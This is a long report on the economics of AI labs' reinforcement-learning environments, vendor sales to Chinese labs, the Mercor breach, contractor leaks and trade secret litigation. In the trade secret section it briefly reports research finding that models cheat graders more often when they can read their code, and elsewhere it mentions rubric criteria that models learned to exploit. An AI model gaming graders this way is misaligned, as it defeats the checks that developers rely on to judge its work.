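The middle case has 300 website copies because OpenAI reportedly bought hundreds. The high case has 300,000 tasks, which is six months of purchases at the 50,000 a month that Mercor's Brendan Foody says some labs might buy. The staff are only the lab's own engineers and reviewers, since the price of a task already covers the vendor's staff. The low case's share of reworked tasks comes from Anthropic's review, which flagged more than 10% of its production environments, and the middle case's share comes from OpenAI's estimate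 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. The formula uses the same cost for reworking a task as for making a new one. This overstates the cost of small repairs, since the engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro needed only about 50 minutes per task.

The total depends most on the price of tasks. In the middle case, doubling that price would add $130 million, while doubling the price of every complex application would add only $15 million. If just 5% of the tasks in the middle case cost $20,000 each, the average price would rise from $1,000 to $1,950 and the total to about $325 million.

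The original lab may have paid much more for its suite than a rebuild would cost. If the prices in the middle case are for non-exclusive sales, buying exclusive rights to the whole suite would bring the total to about $650–800 million. Someone rebuilding the suite only to train a model would not need those rights.

### Comparison with reported budgets

The high case is close to the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year. That discussion was in 2025, and Anthropic may have spent less. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. Wing VC's lower figure is more credible because the firm has invested in Bespoke Labs, an environment vendor, and so has more reason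 to overstate the market than to understate it.

AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026) reports a far higher estimate from the data consultant Sean Cai, who puts each lab's spending on data work at $10–15 billion a year but does not make clear what that includes. It almost certainly includes more than purchases from vendors, since Gartner expects the whole market to spend only $6.48 billion on data for AI in 2027.

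Chinese labs spend much less with American vendors. Forbes reported that the six largest together spend about $500 million a year, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. That averages about $83 million each, so the middle case would equal almost two and a half years of one lab's average spending on these vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the $500 million covers more than environments, and there is no separate estimate for environments alone.

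Prices in China allow another rough check. One team told 虎嗅网 that 10,000 to 100,000 good items are enough to train a model to a fairly high standard in some fields, and another had divided its model's work into 80 to 90 fields. At 10,000 items each, 85 fields would need 850,000 items, which would cost about $125–375 million at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per item. The quantity is much higher than in any of the three cases and the price per item is lower than in the middle one, but the totals are similar.

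The middle case is about 1% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and the high case is about 6%. A leading lab could therefore easily afford to replace a suite, but a smaller lab might have to choose which fields to cover.

### What automatic generation saves

Much of the cost of a coding task comes from finding a suitable bug and getting the surrounding software to run. The first version of SWE-rebench searched real projects for bugs and kept 21,336 tasks out of 450,000 pull requests, or less than 5%. Kourabi and Patel describe a cheaper method called SWE-smith, in which a model installs the latest version of a project and the pipeline then creates bugs in four ways:

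- A model adds subtle errors to working functions.
- A program makes fixed changes, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or removing a loop.
- A model undoes real pull requests in the current code.
- The pipeline combines several small bugs into one harder task.

SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test, so the project's own tests can serve as the grader. One installation can produce many tasks.

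The 2026 pipeline Envs-FORGE used fewer than three million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At $15 per million tokens, that is at most 45 cents each, less than 1/400 the price of a $200 task. But Envs-FORGE starts from tasks that already work, and this estimate excludes the cost of running containers.

Testing tasks to find the useful ones costs more than writing them. Erdil and colleagues give 100,000 tokens as a typical length for an attempt in 2025, so eight attempts at a task would cost $12 at the same token price. If only one task in ten were sound and suitably difficult, each usable task would cost about $125. That is still cheaper than buying one, but it removes most of the saving on a task that sells for $200.

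Erdil and colleagues argue that generated tasks are less varied than hand-made ones and give weaker training signals. Their company sells hand-made tasks, so it benefits if labs agree. Public experiments suggest that the loss of quality depends on the field. Synthetic coding problems have compared well with real ones, but model-written rubrics have done much worse than rubrics written carefully by people, and shallow copies of web applications have done much worse than deeper simulations. Kourabi and Patel expect labs to combine real and synthetic coding tasks, because real pull requests contain realistic bugs and synthetic tasks can cover more of the code.

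Mixing model-generated and expert-written tasks would lower the middle estimate by about two-fifths. Suppose models generate 70,000 of the 100,000 tasks at $125 each and experts write the rest at $1,000 each. With the same share of rework, the tasks would cost about $50 million instead of $130 million, and the whole suite about $121 million. Expert tasks and staff make up most of the remaining cost, so cheaper generation wouldn't lower the total much further unless models could also replace the experts.

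According to 虎嗅网, a lab might also turn 100,000 purchased tasks into 300,000 by changing their form. This cuts the price per task to a third, but the model presumably learns less from the new tasks than from the originals, since the content is the same.

### Months as well as money

The middle case would require about 870,000 hours of expert work, if two-thirds of the $130 million for tasks goes to experts at an assumed $100 an hour. Mercor's contractors worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, so its whole network could do that much work in about a month. A new team of 500 full-time experts would need about ten months.

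Extra money cannot remove all the delay, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Engineers have to build an application before experts can write tasks in it, and a model has to attempt the tasks before anyone can find the flaws in their graders. According to Kourabi and Patel, contracts with experts typically last at least three months. Six to twelve months therefore seems plausible for the middle case, if the lab can find enough experienced people to supervise the work.

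By then the leader's suite will have changed. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, told Shao that his company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to frontier models, which would make them 2.8 to 4 times as complex after a year. If costs rose in proportion, matching the leader's newer tasks would cost $370–520 million instead of $130 million. Wu has an interest in convincing customers to keep buying, and costs may rise more slowly if models do more of the building. But even without any increase in complexity, a suite that takes a year to rebuild will be a year out of date.

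A ten-month delay could waste about $158 million of computing, compared with $201 million for the whole middle-case suite. This estimate assumes a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's projected computing budget, which would spend about $158 million a month on research computing. If poor environments made a tenth of that computing useless, the lab would lose about $16 million a month.

### What a thief would save

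The cost of rebuilding a suite is a poor measure of its value to a thief, who may have no use for much of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list dependence on context among the distinctive properties of data, and pass rates are a clear example. Suppose a follower steals the middle-case suite, but only 40,000 of the tasks are at a suitable difficulty for its model. If the follower could have generated half of those for $125 each and bought the rest, substitutes for all 40,000 would have cost about $29 million, including rework. The applications would have cost another $21 million. The theft would therefore save the follower about $50 million at first, a quarter of what the suite cost to build, plus several months of work.

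Stealing an environment also saves little when a vendor sells it to anyone, because the thief avoids only the non-exclusive price. The saving is larger for environments that a lab built itself or bought exclusively, since no other lab can buy those. ChinaTalk notes that a vendor can still use what it learned from an exclusive project to avoid the same mistakes in a similar one, so another customer may be able to buy a close substitute.

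The estimate is too low in one respect, because it assumes that every purchase is useful, while real buyers waste money on bad environments. According to 虎嗅网, model companies in China have begun measuring the return on the data they buy and have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was a mess. ChinaTalk says that Chinese labs reportedly buy exactly the same products as American labs because they know those products work. If only one environment in three improved a model, a buyer who didn't know which ones worked would pay for three, on average, to get a useful one. A thief who took a leading lab's current suite would get environments that the lab had already tested and chosen to keep.

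The theft could cost the original lab more than it saves the thief. The lab can still train on its files, but it loses the exclusivity it paid for. Buying all the environments and tasks in the middle case exclusively would have cost it about $450–600 million more than the ordinary price.

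## Sales, breaches and leaks through vendors and contractors

Chinese labs can lawfully buy environments from American vendors, and these sales are better documented than any theft. Attackers have broken into Mercor, one of the largest vendors. Tens of thousands of contractors also see parts of the training material while they write it. Nobody has shown publicly that a rival lab gained from the breach or from a contractor's leak.

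### What Chinese labs buy

The usual estimate of these sales, $500 million a year, comes from an August 2026 Forbes report. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk about the report, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, basing it on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore second-hand, and it covers ordinary labelling as well as environments.

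Published figures for individual vendors account for only about $90 million of the estimated $500 million. According to ChinaTalk, AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, which would be $40 million a year at the $2 billion annual rate that Mercor advertises. Surge AI could account for much of the rest, since it claimed $1.2 billion in annual revenue, according to Exame's *Treinar inteligência artificial virou ouro* (2025). If it doesn't, the estimate is probably too high.

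Mercor's chief executive has since given a lower figure. In December he confirmed having Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Both figures could be right, because the 2% covers a single quarter and Mercor has grown quickly. He was responding to criticism from the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, and he denied helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both critics have an interest in the matter. Micro1, for example, is a rival vendor worth $4.1 billion at its latest funding round, according to Chouhan in *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12*. But Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

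ChinaTalk lists nine vendors with Chinese business: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varies by company and does not establish that all nine sold environments. The table shows the evidence for the three vendors with the most detailed reports.

| Vendor | Reported Chinese customers | Evidence | Did it sell environments? |
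|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba and an unnamed lab | Data that ChinaTalk saw, messages that Forbes saw, and an anonymous source at the unnamed lab | Yes, for software engineering, according to the data |
| Surge AI | Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai | Reports by Forbes and SemiAnalysis | SemiAnalysis believes so |
| AfterQuery | Not named | Revenue figures | Unclear |

The messages Forbes saw suggested that an Alibaba employee had arranged purchases from Mercor, but did not show what was bought. EconoTimes describes a guide in which Mercor reports training Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 of its tasks. After training, the model's score on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba, but the result suggests that Alibaba could have used such tasks without much adaptation.

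Sales of environments for hacking or biology would be the most sensitive. ChinaTalk warns about both, but EconoTimes notes that its investigation did not establish that any vendor had sold them to a Chinese lab. However, there is evidence of demand. Roko's Basilisk reports that at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Tencent had a request ready for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

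### Buying what the leaders bought

Buying the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lets Chinese labs avoid some environments with buggy software or bad graders. Forbes BiH says this saves them months of development and testing.

ChinaTalk argues that saving rollouts is worth more to a Chinese lab than to an American one because Chinese chips have too little high-bandwidth memory. During a rollout, a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time moving data in and out of memory. But a buyer saves only some of its rollouts, because it still has to run them in the environments it keeps. If a lab would otherwise have tried three environments, with the same number of rollouts in each, and kept one, knowing which to buy would save two-thirds of its rollouts, or one-third if it would have kept two.

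Labs pay several times the ordinary price for exclusive rights, which stop a vendor from selling the same files to someone else. But the vendor's staff still remember which bugs spoiled the first version, which criteria a model learned to exploit and which experts wrote reliable rubrics. Surge's website advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work", according to ChinaTalk. According to Roko's Basilisk, vendors develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use them to make standard packages for several buyers.

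This experience is most useful to a country whose own vendors lack it. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But by November, Chinese data companies were selling records of professional work at published prices, so the gap may be closing.

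### Why vendors resell

Reselling a finished task is far more profitable than making a new one. At Mercor's second-quarter gross margin of 33%, a new $2,000 task leaves the company about $660 after direct costs. Selling a second copy at the same price would leave nearly $2,000, as much as three new tasks. Vendors also have reason to resell quickly, because tasks soon become too easy for models. Labs some months behind the leaders are natural second customers.

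Roko's Basilisk argues that vendors have such thin margins and so few customers that they can hardly refuse Chinese business, and that only a rule could stop them from taking it. This seems true of AfterQuery, which would lose half its revenue by refusing, but not of Mercor, which would lose 1–2%. Mercor would mainly lose the chance to expand its Chinese sales.

When Forbes asked about these sales, Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose their customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese labs. Scale AI did withdraw from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Roko's Basilisk. *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, by Jeans and Cai, describes what may be the same deal. Scale would have provided insights for TikTok's advertisers, so it was probably not refusing to sell training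 environments when it gave up the deal.

### Calls for restrictions and the case against them

*AI Data Annotation Risks*, a September 2025 white paper from the American advocacy group ARI, called on the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to monitor data companies. One concern was that a foreign investor might get access to a vendor's data without buying any of it. American labs already have the same worry about investments by their rivals. Google was among the labs that planned to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in it, according to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, which cites Reuters.

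Dagher makes the most detailed proposal. A 2024 presidential order led to a Justice Department rule that bans or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China. The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it does not cover most environments. Dagher wants a new order and a similar rule for AI training data. The new rule would ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers and, for every other sale, require the vendor to find out who owns the customer and what the customer will train.

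He thinks the government could enforce this because vendors have only a few well-known customers. Existing law also provides rewards for people who report violations, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might do so. But a contractor who doesn't know the client's name could not report a forbidden sale.

The proposal may also miss much of the trade because of its legal basis. To avoid free-speech objections and an exemption for "informational materials", Dagher would regulate data only when a vendor sells it as a service designed to the customer's specification. Ready-made datasets, which vendors have the most reason to resell, are not made to any one customer's specification, so the rule might not cover them.

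Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), a free-market advocacy group, wants restrictions on advanced proprietary training products but not on public research or open academic datasets. Townhall reports that CASE also wants federal contractors that do sensitive AI work to disclose their Chinese customers. Surge is an obvious target of this proposal because it has worked for the US Army and Air Force and reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes this label, and CASE does not claim that Tencent received classified material.

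The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restrictions would damage open-source AI work in the United States, because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own networks of experts would survive them. He presumably means that smaller American labs depend on ready-made datasets, which vendors can sell more cheaply if they have more customers. This is a serious concern for a vendor like AfterQuery, but Mercor's datasets could hardly depend on 1–2% of its revenue. Roko's Basilisk argues that a rule would also have to specify which kinds of professional expertise people may sell abroad, since lawyers, doctors and engineers in dozens of countries produce this material.

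Under a ban, Chinese labs could still hire experts directly, have models write tasks, or distil a leading model. Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China but thinks raising the cost is worthwhile. A ban would probably have a small effect in coding and a larger one in fields with few public tasks, such as law and finance.

China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of important training data abroad. Dagher and Roko's Basilisk take this as a sign that the data has strategic value. The evidence is weak, since a government may also restrict exports to gain a bargaining advantage.

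### The Mercor breach

The breach of Mercor in March 2026 began with a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program call models from many companies. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with outside software that the victim installs. A vendor that uses models to draft documents and test tasks needs software of this kind, so protecting its own code well would not have been enough.

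On 30 March, a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Shortly afterwards, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that outsiders did not know exactly what had leaked. The table separates what is known from what people claimed or feared.

| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| Attackers broke into Mercor | Reports by Kannegieter and 茄子 |
| Meta paused its contracts with Mercor | The same reports |
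| The stolen data included source code, recorded interviews and personal information | The attackers' claim |
| The sellers wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy | An unconfirmed allegation |
| The data revealed how labs develop their models | Meta's reported concern |
| Chinese labs would try to get the data | Kannegieter's prediction |

The claimed size is weak evidence of how many environments the attackers took. At 100 megabytes each, 40,000 recorded interviews would fill four terabytes, and Mercor interviews many more people than it hires. It claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. The most valuable files could be very small, since rubrics are short texts.

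Kannegieter calls the alleged price a bargain, because Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. But the price could be low because the sellers had few useful training files, did not recognise the ones they had, or hoped to sell many copies.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days and had not resumed them by late July, according to 茄子. The effect on Mercor's business was limited. 茄子 still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers in July, and Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier.

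Kannegieter predicted that Chinese labs would "surely" try to get the data, because American companies had already accused several of them of distillation. He gave no evidence that any lab had tried. A Chinese lab had less reason to buy stolen files if it could legally order similar ones from Mercor. The most useful stolen files would be those from exclusive projects, which Mercor could not sell to it, and any that showed what American labs were planning.

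The harm to contractors is easier to establish. Kannegieter mentions leaks of their personal information, including Social Security numbers, and says class-action lawsuits were already forming in April. He wants the government to help important data companies with security, as the National Security Agency already does for military contractors.

### What contractors see

The large vendors have too many workers to know most of them well. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to Exame, Scale AI had more than 300,000 registered workers in 2025, and Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports that Surge has more than a million labellers and experts. Many of these people only label images or rate answers, so far fewer write tasks for environments.

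凤凰网 describes a Mercor project through the experience of a writer it calls Katya. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing example requests to a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. Reviewers elsewhere then checked the work.

Other projects divide the work further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a social worker, Tasha Kozak, on a team of 40 that writes instructions for fictional cases. A second team reviews the model's answers and a third adds other information, so each person sees only part of the project. But someone in Katya's position still sees a complete request, answer and rubric, the parts a rival could reuse most easily.

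Some contractors see much more. According to Dagher, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated companies, with internal files and working software, for one evaluation suite. One of these professionals might know an entire simulated company well enough to rebuild it.

Before starting work, Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Such software might catch someone who uploads files to a private account, but not someone who photographs the screen with a phone or remembers a rubric. If it stores screenshots, it also creates another copy of the tasks for an attacker to steal.

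Confidentiality terms also discourage disclosure without preventing it. A communications expert asked Bianet to withhold her real name because of the clauses in her contract, and most of the workers interviewed for 凤凰网's article wanted pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They still described their projects in some detail.

Working conditions probably increase the risk, because high turnover exposes the material to more people and insecure work gives them less reason to protect it. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days, then invited her to sign up for another and attend an introductory meeting 45 minutes later. On the project Bianet describes, the client cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) mentions a designer whose $21-an-hour project ended and reappeared days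 later under another name at $16 an hour.

Some of these conditions are now the subject of lawsuits. In *White v. Mercor*, a Texas case, the plaintiffs say Mercor wrongly treats its experts as independent contractors. They allege that it sets their rates, controls their hours, deducts time before paying them and watches their screens with a program called Insightful. Closer supervision protects clients' secrets but makes contractors look more like employees, so security and employment law may conflict. In a California case, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by 17 November, according to Infobae.

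### What one person could carry away

How much a person could take depends mostly on their job. The estimates in the table are judgements based on how labs and vendors divide the work.

| Person | Could take | Would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Dozens of prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and the instructions for writing them | The client's name, other teams' work and the model's pass rates |
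| Vendor manager | Thousands of tasks from several projects, review methods, experts' names and clients' requests | The results of the labs' own training runs |
| Lab engineer | Most of a suite, with graders, pass rates, lists of defects and records of which environments helped | The vendors' networks of experts |

A contractor who works 20 hours a week for 12 weeks and spends four hours on each task would write 60 tasks. To collect a tenth of a 100,000-task suite, a rival would need copies from about 170 such contractors. Hiring the same experts openly would be easier. Mercor's specialists average just over $95 an hour, according to Infobae's *La revolución laboral de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), so a new four-hour task would cost about $380 in pay. A leaking contractor could do more harm by revealing the project's instructions, which may show what the client wants its model to learn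 next.

A vendor manager is a greater risk because one person may handle work for several labs. Scale AI alleges in a trade secret suit that a former employee took confidential client documents to Mercor. Even a manager who takes no files can use their experience of recruiting experts and catching bad work when they move to a new job.

The collection a lab engineer could take would be the most useful, because the lab has already tested it. Copying tens of terabytes of container images might set off an alarm, but the prompts, rubrics, test scripts and container recipes are mostly short text files. A lab could let most staff run training jobs without giving them access to these files, but the engineers who repair the graders need to read them.

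## Trade secret law and its limits for environments and graders

In the United States, if a contractor, manager or engineer takes training files to a rival, the owner's main legal remedy is usually a trade secret suit. A patent would require publishing the contents, and copyright protects a grader's code or a rubric's wording but not the ideas behind them. Lawyers interviewed in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) say AI companies file these suits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

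### The legal test

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, summarises the Act's definition of a trade secret. The information must have independent economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

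The owner must also show misappropriation, which OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) describes as acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or working the secret out independently. A company that receives a secret from someone else is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had been improperly acquired or disclosed.

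The table applies this test to four kinds of material. The entries are judgements, since no court in the cases below has ruled on whether an environment or a rubric is a trade secret.

| Material | Value from secrecy | Reasonable measures | Likely misappropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader file | High after many repairs, low if built from a public project's tests | Restricted access and download logs | Copying it or training on it |
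| Rubric | High in specialised work, low where a model could write a similar one | Confidentiality agreements and monitored accounts | Copying it or rewriting it from memory |
| List of failed task designs | Saves a rival the same failures | Access only for the team that needs it | Using it to decide what not to build |
| Client's project plan | Shows where the client's models are weak and what it will train next | Hiding the client's name and dividing the work | Showing it to another vendor or lab |

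Zeng and colleagues found that a model cheats hardened graders far more often when it can read their source code, so these graders are worth more when they are secret. But anyone can run a published pipeline on the same GitHub pull request and get nearly the same tests, so a court might consider graders built this way readily ascertainable.

A rubric often mixes public and private information. The formula in the bicarbonate rubric is standard medicine, and GPT-4o wrote the whole rubric from a reference answer, so the rubric's owner would have a weak trade secret claim. A rubric that depends on contracts invented for a simulated company would be much easier to protect.

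Failed environment and grader designs can also qualify as trade secrets. The commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, says that secret knowledge of what does not work can have commercial value. But a rival with this knowledge only avoids some mistakes, which leaves the owner with almost no evidence that the rival used it.

Sharing information with a chatbot can make it harder to show that reasonable measures were taken to keep it secret. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a woman without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had taken AI "frameworks" she developed in its public tool. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the judge dismissed the claim because she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. She owned the tool's outputs under OpenAI's terms, but that did not make them secret.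 The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not consider business accounts with confidentiality terms. Still, if a vendor's contractors paste client rubrics into personal chatbot accounts, a defendant could argue that the vendor failed to take reasonable measures, especially if it knew and did nothing.

Courts also expect trade secret claims to be specific. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that details such as the data's sources and the number of data points are trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Tax's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A vendor that can identify a particular grader and the repairs made to it is in a better position than one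 that claims its whole method of making environments as a trade secret.

### Scale AI v. Mercor

The closest case to a dispute between environment vendors concerns documents about customers. On 3 September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. According to Gizmodo, Scale says Ling put the documents in a personal Google Drive after meeting Mercor's chief executive, while he still worked at Scale. Scale also alleges that many of the documents concerned that customer, and that Ling contacted the customer on Mercor's behalf before leaving Scale (Claims Journal, 2025).

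According to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, Mercor said that Ling had told it about old documents in his personal drive. It said it had never accessed them and had offered to have him destroy them. Ling apologised but denied any nefarious intent. The current status of the case is unclear, as the only news item on the case page at Law360 (2025) dates from the day after the filing.

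Documents like these could be worth more to a competing vendor than finished tasks, because they may show what a lab wants to buy and how its current supplier plans to keep the contract. If Ling approached the customer on Mercor's behalf while working for Scale, that would connect Mercor to the alleged wrongdoing more directly than possession of the files alone.

### xAI's two suits

xAI's cases are about training know-how. It accuses Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of stealing its "entire code base". In September 2025 his lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order but said parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job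 offer. The suit and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

xAI sued OpenAI separately later that September. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code. OpenAI replied in its motion that xAI never claimed either man had given it the code. On xAI's own account, Li had uploaded the code to his personal cloud storage, and Fraiture had deleted his copy before starting at OpenAI.

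Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the complaint described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI had done. The order against Li had also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li never started work there and xAI therefore had no basis for suggesting that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, but the judge refused because xAI should have investigated before suing.

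The revised complaint focused on one event. xAI alleged that Li had disclosed Grok 4's reinforcement learning and post-training techniques in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had already denied that any such presentation took place. On 15 June the judge dismissed the case without another chance to revise it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* gives two grounds:

- A slide marked "confidential" would not have told OpenAI that it was seeing trade secrets, since the word could have referred to Li's own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.
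- Even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them, and acquiring a secret requires active conduct.

The court therefore never decided whether the techniques were secret or whether Li had revealed them. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, but the judge refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

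Under this ruling, a lab does not break the law just because a job candidate volunteers a description of a former employer's graders. The lab could be liable if it asked for the graders or knowingly trained on them. Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges this kind of conduct involving hardware. Apple says that one of its former engineers used a security flaw to download files after leaving, and that OpenAI told candidates to bring actual parts and prototypes to interviews. In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the claims speculation (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

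### Who owns a contractor's task

A lab usually gets a task through a chain of contracts, from expert to vendor to lab. Employers generally own the copyright in what employees write for their jobs, but independent contractors keep theirs unless they sign it over or an exception applies. One exception lets the parties agree in writing to treat certain commissioned works, including tests and answer material for tests, as if an employee had written them. It is unclear whether that covers a test written for a language model, so a careful vendor would have contractors assign their rights anyway. Contractors claim in Texas that Mercor wrongly denies them employee status, and if they win, that may strengthen Mercor's ownership of their work.

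An assignment cannot transfer rights that the contractor never had. A lawyer who bases a simulated case on a real project might include a client's or law firm's confidential information. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that the suits contractors filed after Mercor's data breach include a claim that the company trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If such a claim were true, a lab that had reason to know where the material came from could be sued over an environment it had paid for.

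### Resale, skill and independent work

A trade secret can have several lawful holders. A vendor can sell the same environment to five labs and still protect it, as long as each must keep it confidential. But the more competitors have it, the less valuable its secrecy becomes, and none of the five labs could object to another using it. If a vendor owns the files and sells them to a Chinese lab, the sale is not misappropriation unless the vendor had promised the files or their contents to someone else. The proposed limits on sales to China would therefore need new rules.

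Trade secret law does not protect much of what experienced staff know, especially in California. The state rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a court infer that a former employee will use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California court held that suing over an employee's use of their own knowledge would amount to an after-the-fact ban on competing. A vendor's manager can therefore take tacit know-how about supervising experts or spotting weak graders to a rival. Reproducing a client's rubric from memory would be riskier, because the rubric is specific information that remains secret even if someone memorises it.

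Independent creation is a complete defence, and it is often believable for environments. Two labs can turn the same public bug into nearly identical tasks, and two tax experts may write similar criteria for the same return. Similarity is stronger evidence of copying when the shared material is arbitrary, such as a fictional company's staff list or a strange workaround in a grader.

### Proving use from a finished model

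A rival can train on stolen tasks without including them in its product, so the tasks' owner usually sees only the finished model. Beck Reed Riden describes two older kinds of evidence that might help. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the defendant's software had the same peculiar bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested wholesale copying. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a self-driving car company demonstrated advanced capabilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. An expert said nobody could have developed them independently so quickly, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction.

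A builder could try to create evidence like Autodesk's by putting an invented function name in the reference solution and checking whether a rival's model writes it. This would work best if the rival fine-tuned its model on the solution. In RL, the model would not be shown the solution and would almost never produce the name by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Even a match would not show how the rival got the task, which it might have bought from the same vendor.

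A rival's speed is also weaker evidence of misappropriation when the product is a language model. The rival could have gained new skills within a few weeks by buying ready-made environments or distilling another model, even though rebuilding a large suite might take six to twelve months. Companies also release models with new capabilities often, so a sudden gain looks less suspicious.

The defendant's internal records would be much better evidence, because training logs usually show which tasks a model attempted. A plaintiff normally gets those records only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and xAI's did not. Beck Reed Riden advises plaintiffs to send a demand to preserve records no later than when they file suit, since a defendant that used stolen material has the most reason to destroy them.

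Winning a trade secret case is worth less after a long delay. The xAI case took about nine months to reach its second dismissal, without the court examining whether a theft had occurred. In about that time, a task for current models could become too easy to be useful for training if its pass rate rose as quickly as scores on FrontierMath. The owner could still claim damages, but an order to stop using the task would achieve little.

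### Enforcement abroad

The federal statute can apply to conduct abroad if some act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. An engineer's sending files from a California office to a foreign lab would probably count as such an act. Enforcing a judgment against the lab would be harder if it had no staff or property in the country, because an American court would have little power over it. The court could act against the engineer, as the order against Li shows, but that would not remove the files from the lab's computers.

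### What contracts add

Contracts between labs and vendors are mostly private, so the table describes what such terms can do, without assuming that every contract includes them.

| Term | What it adds to trade secret law | Main limit |
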